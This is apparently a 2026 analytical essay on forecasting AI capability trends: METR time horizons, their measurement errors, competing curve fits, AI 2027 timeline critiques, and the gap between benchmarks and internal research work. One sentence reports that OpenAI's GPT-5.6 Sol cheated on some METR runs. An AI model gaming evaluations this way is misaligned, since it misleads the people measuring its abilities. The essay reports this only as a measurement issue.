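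In February, METR described the larger suite as nearly saturated. By March the best model was Claude Opus 4.6, and Cotra reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that its horizon was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. In April, Lee (2026) warned in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's chart might soon be obsolete. On 8 May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to the chart, along with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. No task in the suite was longer than 30 hours, so it had few tasks that a stronger model would fail.

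METR restarted the series on 20 November 2026, when Kinniment and colleagues published results from a new suite, TH2, which has much longer tasks. According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, which cites reporting by The Information, models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of task that the best models can complete is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. (METR also tried tasks that call for judgement, on which the models did much worse.)

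A 3.6-month doubling time means tenfold growth in a year, compared with a little over threefold at seven months. At about 110 days, it falls between the January figures for models since 2023 and since 2024, so it is not a sharp break with the earlier data. The choice of doubling time still matters a great deal to forecasters. Growing from a 40-hour week to a working month takes only about two doublings, or about seven months at the new rate and more than a year at the old one.

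### How accurate is a single horizon?

The interval for Claude Opus 4.5 was very wide in the original suite, from under 2 hours to over 20. METR calculates the interval by bootstrapping, which means drawing many random samples from its own tasks and runs and recalculating the horizon for each. The suite had only 14 tasks of eight hours or more, so each estimate depended heavily on which of them the sample included. Kwa wrote that he had no idea whether the model's true horizon was 3.5 hours or 6.5. The 228-task suite narrowed the interval to between 2 hours 50 minutes and 12 hours 9 minutes.

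These intervals treat the length of each task as known, but it often isn't. Nguyen and Fithian found that METR had no valid human time for 29% of the 228 tasks and used an expert's estimate instead. Of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, METR had human times for only 5. In March, a researcher named Barry checked such estimates for METR by comparing them with the times people took on the same tasks. About 80% of the estimates were within a factor of four of the true length. A task that METR lists at 16 hours might therefore take four hours or 64.

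The tasks with the longest estimated lengths are disproportionately ones whose length somebody overestimated, so these errors don't simply average out. The longest tasks are probably shorter than METR thinks, and so are the best models' time horizons. Barry's rough correction reduced those horizons by about 30%, though he couldn't rule out values from 0% to 60%.

Leaving out failed attempts has the opposite effect, lowering METR's time horizons. If an expert gives up on a task after six hours, the task probably takes more than six hours, but METR excludes the attempt because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's length. ErnestScribbler found that counting these failures raised horizons by 28% to 47%. This correction and Barry's nearly cancel when multiplied together, largely by luck.

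METR's curve can also give a model a shorter horizon for a better record. Opus 4.6 occasionally failed very easy tasks. When Barry changed its record so that it had succeeded at every task under 15 minutes, its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The curve has only two adjustable numbers, so failures on easy tasks make it slope more gently everywhere, and a gentler slope reaches 50% at a longer task length. Barry tried about ten other ways of fitting the data and found that reasonable choices could lower the 50% horizon of recent models by up to 35%.

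A handful of tasks can matter just as much. Without the 15% or so of tasks that are public, Opus 4.6's horizon dropped by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all the difference came from five machine-learning tasks that involve optimising something, which this model seems to be unusually good at. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained the model on the public tasks.

All these numbers apply to software and closely related work. METR used the same method in other fields and found similar horizons for mathematics, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by looking at the screen. That gap is five to seven doublings. If both kinds of work improve at the same rate, screen-based work is three to four years behind at seven months per doubling, and about two years behind at 3.6 months. For physical work, Kwa put Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at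 about two minutes.

AI capabilities may not all improve at the same rate. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress had sped up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers and companies can easily train models. It found no speed-up on another benchmark, WeirdML V2, although there were too few earlier results to be confident.

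The method barely works in some fields. METR found that the time humans needed for a video-understanding task was a poor predictor of whether AI could do it. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance software jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and whether models could do it. Price should be a reasonable proxy for hours of work, and Kwa still didn't know why there was no correlation.

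### Why the slope is more reliable than the points

If METR overestimated the length of every task by a factor of two, every horizon would be twice as long as it should be. On a logarithmic scale, the whole line would move up by one doubling, but its slope would stay the same. This is largely why ErnestScribbler found the doubling time much steadier than the horizons.

Errors change the slope of the trend only if they differ between short and long tasks, and even then the effect is small when the trend covers a wide enough range. METR's original tasks cover a range of roughly 10,000 to one, or a little over 13 doublings. If METR had the short tasks right but overestimated the long ones by a factor of two, the true increase would be about 12 doublings, and each would take 8% longer than METR calculated. Kwa made the same point about GPT-2, the oldest model on the graph, saying that the slope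 is much the same whether its horizon was half a second or three seconds.

This protection weakens as the period gets shorter. In the 228-task suite, the horizon is 3.5 minutes for the first version of GPT-4 and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, a difference of only 6.5 doublings. The same twofold error at the top would make the doubling time 18% longer. Such an error is quite possible because most of the long tasks have only estimated lengths. Kwa credits a colleague, Tom Cunningham, with pointing out that it could have led METR to misjudge how much progress accelerated in 2025.

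So the seven-month trend is better supported than the faster recent trends that forecasters now prefer. ErnestScribbler's doubling times changed by less than 10% when human times were treated differently, but METR's post-2023 doubling time changed by 20% when the tasks changed. ErnestScribbler also describes a possible bias that can't be checked with the public data. If METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, the long tasks would look too short compared with the easy ones. The trend line would then be too flat, and real progress would be faster than METR's estimate.

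The choice of curve matters less for the trend in time horizons than for a single model's horizon. A commenter on *How to game the METR plot* notes that many curves fit the success rates reasonably well and still produce an exponential trend.

### Is every doubling the same size?

METR's formula assumes that each doubling of a task's length makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at Berkeley, tested this on the 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They replaced log₂(*t*) in the formula with a flexible curve fitted to the data, using the same curve for every system. They fitted the model to some of the tasks and predicted the results on the others. Their model did better than a version of METR's formula on all twelve of their accuracy measures, though sometimes by a small margin.

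The fitted curve is close to a straight line for most task lengths but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a half-hour task in METR's suite is barely harder for AI than a two-minute one. Raising the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's graph.

Their result changes the horizons of systems in the range of 2 to 15 minutes, in some cases to values outside METR's confidence intervals. GPT-4 is in this range, so a trend that starts in 2023 includes a stretch where a small improvement in ability could add many minutes to the horizon. Horizons have since moved well past 30 minutes, but the data for that trend still include this stretch.

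Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth. They also calculated each system's general ability, the equivalent of *a* in the formula, without converting it to minutes. When they rescaled these abilities to fit METR's axis, the points almost matched METR's own, and were closer to them than Nguyen and Fithian's improved horizons were. METR's graph may therefore record ability well, even though its labels in hours are somewhat misleading. That is reassuring for forecasters who want to know how steadily AI is improving, but less so for those who want to know when AI will be able to do a month's work, because that forecast depends on the labels.

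The existing tasks don't show how difficulty for AI changes with length beyond the range they cover. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why longer tasks should continue the nearly straight line, and their warning applies directly to any suite that includes such tasks. If week-long and month-long tasks are about equally difficult for AI, a modest improvement could quickly raise horizons from a week to a month. Horizons would grow more slowly over any range where difficulty rises steeply with length.

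Very long horizons are also hard to define. All of METR's tasks up to January were self-contained, but people who spend months on a project usually work with others and get feedback along the way. Kwa asks whether a three-year horizon means that an AI could do a three-year project with the usual guidance from a manager, or with no help at all. METR couldn't answer this from its data because none of its tasks involved a back-and-forth with a person.

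### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The main alternative does not use the time humans take on tasks. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into a single scale for comparing models over time. Like Nguyen and Fithian's analysis, it uses item-response theory, a set of methods that exam designers developed to estimate test-takers' ability and the questions' difficulty together.

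This is possible because some models have taken more than one benchmark. Suppose model A has taken only an old benchmark, model C only a new one, and model B both. If B does well on the old benchmark and badly on the new one, the new one is harder, so C's low score may represent more ability than A's high score. The index can therefore continue after any one benchmark saturates, as long as some models have taken both it and its replacement. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that those two models, from Anthropic and OpenAI, were at the top of the index in November 2026.

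The index doesn't use task lengths, so it avoids the problems with estimating them and can draw on a much wider range of tests. But as Nguyen and Fithian point out, a score has no meaning outside the index. Forecasters can extend the trend to 2030, but no score obviously corresponds to a system that can complete a month-long project or to an automated coder. They would first have to work out what score such a system would get, which brings back some of the guesswork of biological anchors.

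### Do any of these scales have equal units?

A more basic objection applies to both METR's scale and Epoch AI's. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that claims about how fast AI is improving need an interval scale, on which one unit always represents the same amount of improvement. Celsius is an interval scale because a one-degree rise is the same amount of warming at any starting temperature. Lewis argues that AI capability has no such scale, and that every existing measure tracks something related to capability but not identical to it.

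Lewis accepts that a model with a higher score is usually better, but argues that the scores can't measure how much better it is. In some kinds of work, such as making scientific breakthroughs, going from no successes to a few could transform the world, and raising the success rate after that would matter much less. In other kinds of work, a small increase in the score might be worth almost nothing.

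If Lewis is right, "AI is improving exponentially" has no definite meaning until somebody specifies the measure. In the invented example above, successive models with *a* at 6, 6.75 and 7.5 have horizons of roughly 4, 8.5 and 17 hours. The horizons grow exponentially while *a* grows linearly, yet both are calculated from the same successes and failures. There is no reason to assume that each extra hour of horizon represents the same gain in capability. The flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found is direct evidence that equal ratios of hours don't represent equal gains either.

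The objection weakens claims about speed more than it weakens forecast dates. Stretching the vertical axis of a graph moves the curve and the threshold together, so they still cross on the same day. To predict when horizons will reach a working month, a forecaster needs only a scale on which the past trend has a simple shape and will keep it. The trend has had a simple shape on a logarithmic scale so far, and Lewis's argument gives no reason to expect that either to continue or to stop.

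Claims that progress has accelerated depend much more on the choice of scale. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's scores on the AECI benchmark measure have been rising 1.9 times as fast since that month. This figure measures the speed-up in capability only if a point represents as much real improvement now as it did before. If a recent point represents half as much, there has been no acceleration, and if it represents twice as much, progress is nearly four times as fast. Whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold in its safety policy therefore depends partly on the choice of scale.

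## Can past data show whether a trend will continue, bend or speed up?

After choosing a scale, forecasters still have to choose which curve to fit to the data. An exponential keeps the same growth rate forever. A sigmoid starts like an exponential and then flattens, while a superexponential curve gets steeper even on a logarithmic scale. Forecasters can use past data to rule out some versions of each, but the data are much more reliable for detecting that a trend has already changed than for predicting when it will change next.

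### Why an early sigmoid looks exponential

The most common sigmoid is the logistic curve:

**h = C / (1 + e^(−*r*(*t* − *m*)))**

Here *C* is the ceiling, *r* is the early growth rate, and *m* is the date of the inflection point, when the quantity reaches half its ceiling and its growth starts to slow down. Long before that point, the curve is almost identical to an exponential with the same growth rate. The sigmoid falls short of the exponential by the fraction *h*/*C*, so it is 1% lower at 1% of its ceiling and 50% lower at the inflection point.

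The table compares an invented quantity that doubles every year with two sigmoids that start out the same way.

| Year | Exponential | Sigmoid with a ceiling of 1,000 | Sigmoid with a ceiling of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| 7 | 128 | 113 | 128 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 | 1,014 |
| 13 | 8,192 | 891 | 7,572 |
| 16 | 65,536 | 985 | 39,590 |

In year 7 the lower sigmoid is 11% below the exponential, and by year 16 it is lower by a factor of 67. Kwa wrote in a January note that the error bars on METR's time horizons have historically been about a factor of two in each direction. With errors that large, a single measurement can't distinguish the curves until around the inflection point. Several measurements make this easier, but the forecaster has to estimate the growth rate from the same data.

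Estimating the ceiling is harder still. On a logistic curve, being 1% below the exponential implies a ceiling 100 times the present value, while being 5% below implies a ceiling of only 20 times. METR gives this sensitivity as a reason for not fitting logistic curves to its trend. It has seen no sign of a slowdown, and it says that with data from only the left side of the curve, small differences can produce "wildly different asymptotes".

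### The plateau that didn't arrive

Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) that METR had dismissed the sigmoid too quickly. In February they fitted one to the horizons of 15 record-setting models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max, and found that the inflection point had already passed, on 6 June 2025. GPT-5 came out two months later with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. If the curve passes close to GPT-5, its ceiling is at most about four and a half hours.

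They also proposed a model that separates two sources of progress:

**horizon = constant × base ability × (1 + constant × reasoning ability)**

Base ability comes mainly from larger models and more data. Reasoning ability comes from training models to work through a problem before answering, and it counts as zero for models without that training. Each ability follows its own sigmoid. Ge and colleagues estimated that the inflection point for base ability was in November 2024 and that the one for reasoning ability would be in June 2026.

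In this model, a series of sigmoids can look like one long exponential. Suppose two abilities each double every year and the horizon is their product. The horizon quadruples every year at first, doubles every year once one ability has levelled off, and stops growing when the other does too. The exponential can continue only if researchers keep finding new abilities to add.

Ge and colleagues said they wanted to show the "fragility" of existing forecasts, not to produce a rigorous one of their own, and that continued exponential growth was plausible. The later conference version, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, has a bolder title but the same stated goal.

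Part of their case was that the sigmoid fitted much better, with a mean squared error of 27 against 340 for METR's exponential. But they measured errors in units of time, while METR fits its line to the logarithm of time, and they acknowledged that this made the comparison unfair. The choice of units largely determines which curve appears to fit better. Suppose a curve predicts a horizon of 30 seconds for an early model whose measured horizon is 3 seconds, and 200 minutes for a recent model whose measured horizon is 160 minutes. The recent model's squared error is about 8,000 times larger than the early model's when measured in minutes, but the early model's is about 100 times larger when measured in doublings.

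A sigmoid fitted to time horizons in minutes only has to match the last few models, and it can miss the early ones by almost any ratio. Fitting to the logarithms of the horizons suits these data better, because METR's uncertainty is roughly proportional to the horizon. The sigmoid also has three adjustable parameters, one more than the exponential, which helps it fit any set of points.

Later models soon passed the fitted ceiling. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, published seven weeks before the paper, was slightly above it at 4 hours 49 minutes, though with a very wide interval. Eleven days after the paper, METR added Claude Opus 4.6. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR first reported about 14.5 hours, then lowered the figure to about 12 after correcting a mistake in its analysis. Part of the rise came from METR's larger task suite, which had raised its estimate of GPT-5's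 horizon by 55%, but a ceiling 55% higher would still be only about seven hours.

METR's June result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours if runs in which the model cheated count as failures, and more than 270 hours if they count as successes (eWeek, 2026). Even the lower figure is more than twice the original ceiling. By November, the best models could finish tasks that take a person about a week.

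In Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander put the paper first in a list of sigmoid forecasts that levelled off too early, ahead of those for solar power and birth rates. Alexander wrote that every exponential has to end, but not necessarily when somebody analyses it.

The two-component model predicted almost the same horizons as METR's exponential until July 2026 and lower ones after that. Both forecasts turned out too low. If horizons double every seven months and reach a working month in 2030, they reach a working week in about 2029, roughly two years later than models actually did. Ge and colleagues were right that the exponential forecast was fragile, but horizons grew faster than it predicted, not slower as they had proposed.

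### Four curves for the same data

A reanalysis from early 2026, *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, tested the problem more directly. It used item-response theory and tried four shapes for the growth of ability over time, with a straight line again corresponding to exponential growth in horizons. The four shapes fitted METR's data about equally well, but they gave these average dates for a 50% horizon:

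| Growth in ability | One-month horizon | 125-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| Levelling off | Almost never | Almost never |

The predicted dates from the first three shapes are within ten months of each other for month-long tasks, but more than two and a half years apart for the 125-year horizon, which the post uses as a possible threshold for an automated coder. The levelling-off curve rarely reaches either horizon.

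The data gave some evidence of acceleration. The power law could have curved in either direction, and the fitted curve had horizons growing faster than exponentially. A commenter objected that the more steeply accelerating shapes would probably fit badly if the analysis included models back to GPT-2. The author then added the older models, and the four shapes still fitted about equally well, although none of them fitted a visible kink in the trend well.

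The author also tried a curve that reaches infinity at a particular date. This Bayesian analysis started from a prior, a range of dates the author considered plausible, and adjusted it to the data. The estimated date hardly moved from the prior, so the data contained almost no information about it.

### A curve that reaches infinity

The timeline model for *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, forecast when a company would have a superhuman coder, an AI that could do the work of its best engineers much faster and more cheaply. The model gave roughly 45% weight to superexponential growth. On that curve, the 80% time horizon starts at 15 minutes in 2025 and first doubles in 4.5 months, and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

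The total time is the sum of a geometric series:

**4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + …) = 4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45 months**

The series has infinitely many terms, but they shrink fast enough for the sum to be finite. The curve therefore fits an unlimited number of doublings into three years and nine months:

| Doublings | Time horizon | Months, each doubling 10% faster | Months, constant doubling time |
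|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8 hours | 18 | 23 |
| 10 | 6 working weeks | 29 | 45 |
| 20 | 131 working years | 40 | 90 |
| 30 | 134,000 working years | 43 | 135 |
| No limit | Infinite | 45 | Never |

titotal, in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, worked out the equation behind this curve, which the authors had described only in words. titotal, a computational physicist who writes under that name, pointed out that the date of infinity is the initial doubling time divided by the percentage reduction. It doesn't depend on the starting horizon or on the horizon that a superhuman coder needs. A Reddit user had changed the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the curve's most likely date for a superhuman coder was still the middle of 2026.

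titotal accepted that a curve with an infinity in it could still be a good approximation over a short period, but thought that the authors had given little reason for choosing this one. They had also fixed the 10% reduction without allowing for any uncertainty, although it was one of the most influential numbers in the model. Reducing it to 5% would move infinity from 45 months to 90.

The authors offered several arguments for superexponential growth. One was that METR's trend had recently sped up, but titotal replied that this could be a temporary jump or a move to a faster exponential. Another was that companies were releasing models sooner after training them. titotal showed that this would make recent progress look faster than it was, and the authors agreed to remove the argument. They also suggested that going from one-month to two-month tasks takes less new skill than going from one-day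 to two-day tasks. titotal doubted this because AI has far fewer examples of long projects to learn from.

The authors replied in detail several months later and accepted that the model had errors, including a bug in how it calculated AI's effect on the speed of research. Fixing that bug alone pushed the median date back by nine months. In total, the corrections prompted by titotal and another critic, plus a few of the authors' own, moved Lifland's median for the time-horizon model from August 2027 to November 2029.

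In response to the nanosecond test, they argued that the speed of doubling should depend on how capable AI is, not on the calendar, so anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling. This is a good answer, because the test lowered the starting horizon but kept a first doubling time that no longer made sense. Going from 15 nanoseconds to 15 minutes takes about 36 doublings. Extending the curve backwards makes each earlier doubling longer, so those 36 would take about 160 years. But the reply doesn't offer a better way to choose the 10%.

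The authors also said they should have given superexponential growth a probability above 45%. Their main argument was that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, so growth must eventually become superexponential if such an AI is possible with finite compute. They added that long projects depend more on general skills, such as planning and correcting mistakes, so improving those skills should help with many long tasks at once.

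The argument from infinite horizons is sound if its premises are true, but it doesn't establish when the acceleration starts. Horizons could grow almost exponentially until shortly before AI surpassed people at everything. The authors recognised this possibility, though they expected the acceleration to be visible earlier. Lifland's intuition was that the acceleration would become substantial at horizons of weeks to months, and that the curve they had used was too steep for shorter tasks. METR's data provided almost no evidence about horizons that long when the authors replied.

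The later AI Futures Model keeps the same kind of curve but measures progress in effective compute instead of months. Its "doubling difficulty growth factor" is the amount of effective compute needed for one doubling of the horizon, divided by the amount needed for the previous doubling. A factor of 1 gives exponential growth, and a factor below 1 gives superexponential growth. Its authors chose a median of 0.92, based partly on intuition and partly on how well different values matched the past. METR warned in its January note that changing this factor can move the automated coder's predicted arrival anywhere between 2028 and 2050.

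By August 2026, Lifland and colleagues had switched to coding uplift, partly because of disagreement about superexponential growth. They had not needed to settle that disagreement to change their forecast in April, since much of the change came from a shorter estimate of the current doubling time. Kokotajlo and colleagues had lowered that estimate from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5, and Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

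### The acceleration of 2024

Past data can show fairly clearly that progress has already sped up. In April 2026, Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each of four measures of AI capability, including its own index and the logarithm of METR's time horizon. It fitted each curve only to data up to a certain date, predicted the following months, and repeated the test with more data. This is a harder test than fitting points the analyst has already seen, because an overly flexible curve tends to predict badly.

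On three of the four measures, a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models, described the data most accurately. Reasoning models had a one-off jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast. But several smoothly accelerating curves did about as well on each measure, so Epoch AI couldn't determine a precise growth rate. A jump to a new straight line and a steady acceleration would lead to very different forecasts for 2030.

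Drawing the two lines also requires knowing which models are reasoning models. OpenAI released the first of them in September 2024, so nobody could have drawn the second line a year earlier. Epoch AI's result describes what happened when a new method arrived, but forecasters can't use it to predict when the next one will arrive.

Knowing the probable cause of the acceleration didn't make its end easy to predict either. *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year*, a post from early 2026, estimated that horizons had been doubling about every 3.5 months since 2024. It predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, because companies would soon be using so much of their compute for reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training behind reasoning models, that they could no longer increase it as quickly. The reasoning was plausible, but the reported doubling time was still about 3.6 months in November, though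 the slowdown could still come in 2027.

There may have been a second acceleration. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) compared the company's progress since October 2025 with its earlier progress. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives METR's estimate that the yearly rise in scores on Anthropic's combined benchmark measure increased from about 15 points to about 29. METR's 95% interval for the speed-up was 1.5-fold to 2.8-fold, but different assumptions about task difficulty gave values from 1.1, which would mean hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. METR also had evidence from inside the company, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how much that evidence adds.

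If METR is right, the speed-up surprised even people who had built acceleration into their model. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI itself was speeding up progress to 1.7 times its historical rate. Less than three months earlier, a speed-up at least that large by November had a chance of under 4% in the most aggressive version of their model.

### How long should an unexplained trend last?

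For people who don't trust any model of what drives AI progress, Alexander suggests defaulting to Lindy's Law, the rule of thumb that a process will probably continue for about as long as it has already lasted. His example is a geyser with a sign showing when it last erupted. Another eruption within the hour is likely if the last one was ten minutes ago, but would be an extraordinary coincidence if it was 100,000 years ago.

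The rule follows from assuming that the observer has arrived at a random moment in the trend's life. Suppose the trend has lasted *t* years so far and will last *T* years in total. The fraction already over, *t*/*T*, is then equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The trend ends within *s* more years if *T* is less than *t* + *s*, which means that the fraction is greater than *t*/(*t* + *s*). The chance of that is

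**1 − *t*/(*t* + *s*) = *s*/(*t* + *s*)**

Alexander counts the current era of AI from 2019, which makes it seven years old. The chance that it ends within two more years is 2/9, or 22%. Setting *s* equal to *t* gives 50%, so the median forecast is another seven years. (The mean is infinite, because the formula leaves some chance of extremely long trends.)

The answer depends heavily on when the trend began:

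| Starting point | Approximate age in years | Chance of ending within two years |
|---|---|---|
| 2017, when Alexander dates the first GPT model | 9 | 18% |
| 2019, the usual start of the scaling era | 7 | 22% |
| 2024, when progress sped up | 2 | 50% |
| October 2025, the possible second speed-up | 1 | 67% |

These starting points belong to different trends. AI has been improving quickly since at least 2019, but horizons have been doubling every four months or so only since 2024. Alexander words the rule to count from the last time the trend changed shape, which favours the later date for anyone extrapolating the recent rate. The 22% is a reasonable default for the chance that rapid progress of some kind will stop, but someone who extends the four-month doubling time should use something closer to 50%. The rule also doesn't predict whether a trend will end by slowing down or speeding up,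 and the seven-month trend ended in 2024 by speeding up.

The assumption that we observe a trend at a random moment is doubtful too. People don't pick trends to study at random, and they usually choose the starting date after looking at the graph. Someone who sees a new bend in every noisy stretch of data will always be looking at a young trend, and so will always expect it to end soon. Alexander recommends the rule only to people who have no better information, but forecasters do know something about chip supply, budgets and planned data centres.

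Still, the rule gives a rough idea of how far to trust an extrapolation. At one doubling every 3.6 months, going from tasks that take a working week to tasks that take a working month takes about seven months. The chance that the trend changes before then is about 8% if the trend is seven years old and 24% if it is two years old. Reaching tasks that take a working year takes about 20 months, which raises those chances to 19% and 46%. The extrapolation is a reasonable guide to the next couple of doublings with either starting date, but with the later date, the trend has only slightly better than even odds of holding until year-long tasks.

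## Do gains on benchmarks carry over to real work and to risk?

Even if METR's trend continues to 2030, it will only describe the length of software tasks that AI can finish under test conditions. To estimate risk from it, a forecaster has to judge how well the same systems will do in ordinary work, and then how likely that ability is to cause harm.

METR's researchers wrote in the abstract of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) that the real-world meaning of benchmark performance "remains unclear". METR's original tasks were well-defined, self-contained and easy to verify, as Lee points out, and a lot of human work is none of these.

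### Work inside OpenAI and Google

In November 2026, the technology writer Ramez Naam tried to measure the gap between benchmark performance and real work in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He converted scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into time horizons on METR's scale, then compared them with horizons from AI use inside OpenAI and Google. All the horizons are for 80% success.

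| Source of the longer horizon | Multiple of OpenAI's internal horizon | Multiple of Google's internal horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Index scores, same models | 33 | 41 |
| Original *AI 2027* scenario | 111 | 114 |
| Index scores, best models on 1 September | 133 | 177 |

The last row compares a benchmark-based horizon of 26.7 hours with internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

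Naam took the OpenAI data from *Research acceleration* (2026), which the company published on 18 November. An earlier OpenAI report from September, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), described how the company scores such work. An AI agent reviewed sessions in which OpenAI's researchers had given tasks to coding agents, and judged whether each task had succeeded. OpenAI grouped the tasks by its estimate of how long they would take a person and left out those with an uncertain outcome. If it used the same method in November, its horizon differs from METR's in almost every respect, because the tasks are whatever researchers happened to need, nobody timed a human doing them, and no fixed program scored the results.

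Google's figure comes from the Gemini 4 Argon model card. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) concluded that there was "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", although AI was automating some parts of the work.

One of the three objections Naam considers in an addendum is that the Epoch index may be the wrong measure to convert. The conversion is shaky for the best models, because METR considered its old suite unreliable above 16 hours, but the gap doesn't depend on the index. On METR's new suite, the best models have a 50% horizon of about a working week. If their 80% horizon is a fifth of that, it is 8 hours, still 40 times OpenAI's 12 minutes.

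Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of both companies. Naam used little or no Anthropic data because the company hasn't published figures as detailed as OpenAI's. He called it irresponsible that Anthropic had made METR redact the most compelling evidence from its recent assessment of the company. Anthropic told METR that the redactions were meant to withhold information that could speed up other developers. A lead for Anthropic could help explain the 133 and 177, which use the best models available, but not the 33 and 41, which compare the same models on benchmarks and at work.

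The third objection, that some of the internal tasks were impossible, may be the most damaging. A researcher might ask for something that can't be done, or describe it so badly that nobody could do it. If 10% of tasks are like this, an agent has to succeed at 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. The table shows how much this would shorten the horizon, using METR's curve with the slope from the earlier invented example.

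| Impossible tasks | Success needed on the others | 80% horizon shrinks by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 89% | 1.9 |
| 15% | 94% | 3.6 |
| 19% | 99% | 16 |
| 20% | 100% | No horizon at any length |

So if slightly under a fifth of the tasks were impossible, that could produce a 33-fold gap by itself. At 50% success, the same share would shorten the horizon by less than a factor of two, but the gap there is also large. According to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), OpenAI's agents complete 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. A working week is 10 to 20 times as long. Impossible tasks may therefore have inflated Naam's ratios, but they probably don't account for most of the gap at 50%.

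A single internal horizon also averages over very different kinds of work. Udinmwen reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running finished models).

### What the gap does to a forecast

A constant gap would delay a forecast but not overturn it. A thirty-three-fold gap is about five doublings, which would take 18 months at one doubling every 3.6 months. A growing gap is more serious because it means that performance on real work is improving more slowly than benchmark performance. Naam found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than either *AI 2027* or extrapolations of METR's trend had predicted.

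However, four months is little more than one doubling at the recent rate, and the internal tasks may have been getting harder. OpenAI reported in September that its researchers were increasingly delegating higher-level and longer tasks. Sorting tasks by length only partly corrects for this, because people may also give agents trickier three-hour jobs as the agents improve. The success rate on three-hour jobs would then rise more slowly than the agents' ability. Naam's evidence that real work lags behind benchmarks is therefore much stronger than his evidence that the lag is growing.

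Agents with a short 80% horizon can also do a lot of useful work. OpenAI said in September that it had built an automated "research intern", able to do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its research organisation was running 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour, though over half of the agents' successes on four-to-eight-hour tasks had involved at least one human intervention.

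Unreliable agents can save time if their work is quick to check. Suppose a researcher gives an agent a task that would take three hours by hand, spends 20 minutes checking the result, and redoes the task if the agent has failed. With a 46% success rate, this takes the researcher 117 minutes on average, about a third less than doing the task alone. If checking takes 90 minutes, the average rises to 187 minutes, which is slightly longer than working without the agent.

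Even large time savings on individual tasks may not speed up a whole project by much. Jones's economics paper *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* argues that the overall effect depends on the share of research tasks AI performs, how productive it is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are. If AI did half of a project's work ten times as fast and the other half took as long as before, the project would go only 1.8 times as fast. OpenAI similarly says that the tasks hardest to automate will take up more of researchers' effort.

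### Tasks that need judgement

The kinds of task that are easiest to put in a benchmark are also the easiest to train AI on. Reinforcement learning makes the behaviour behind successful attempts more likely, and it needs a huge number of scored attempts to do so. A program that checks each answer in one second can score a million of them in under 12 days on one computer, while an expert who needs half an hour for each would take about 250 working years. For a decision such as which research direction to pursue, finding out whether one attempt had succeeded might take months.

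Benchmark designers, like developers choosing training tasks, want work that is easy to score objectively, so their tests overrepresent the work that training improves fastest. Models would therefore improve faster on benchmarks than on ordinary work even if nobody trained on the benchmarks themselves.

Kinniment and colleagues tried to correct for this in November by including tasks that call for judgement. Newsroom America, summarising an MIT Technology Review article, describes two of them. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

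METR (2026) had used a similar task in September, when it tested Claude Opus 5.5 before release with a dataset of rated conceptual arguments. The evaluation also included a restricted version of a competition to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Training speed can be measured with a clock, but scoring an argument requires someone to judge what a good argument is. "Worse than people" is therefore a less definite result on the philosophical task than it would be on a coding test.

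The models were nonetheless improving at evaluation design. METR rated models from a year earlier "clearly below the bar" and newer ones such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. Humans grade these tasks on only a few levels, which leaves little to extrapolate from.

### Tasks AI can't do yet

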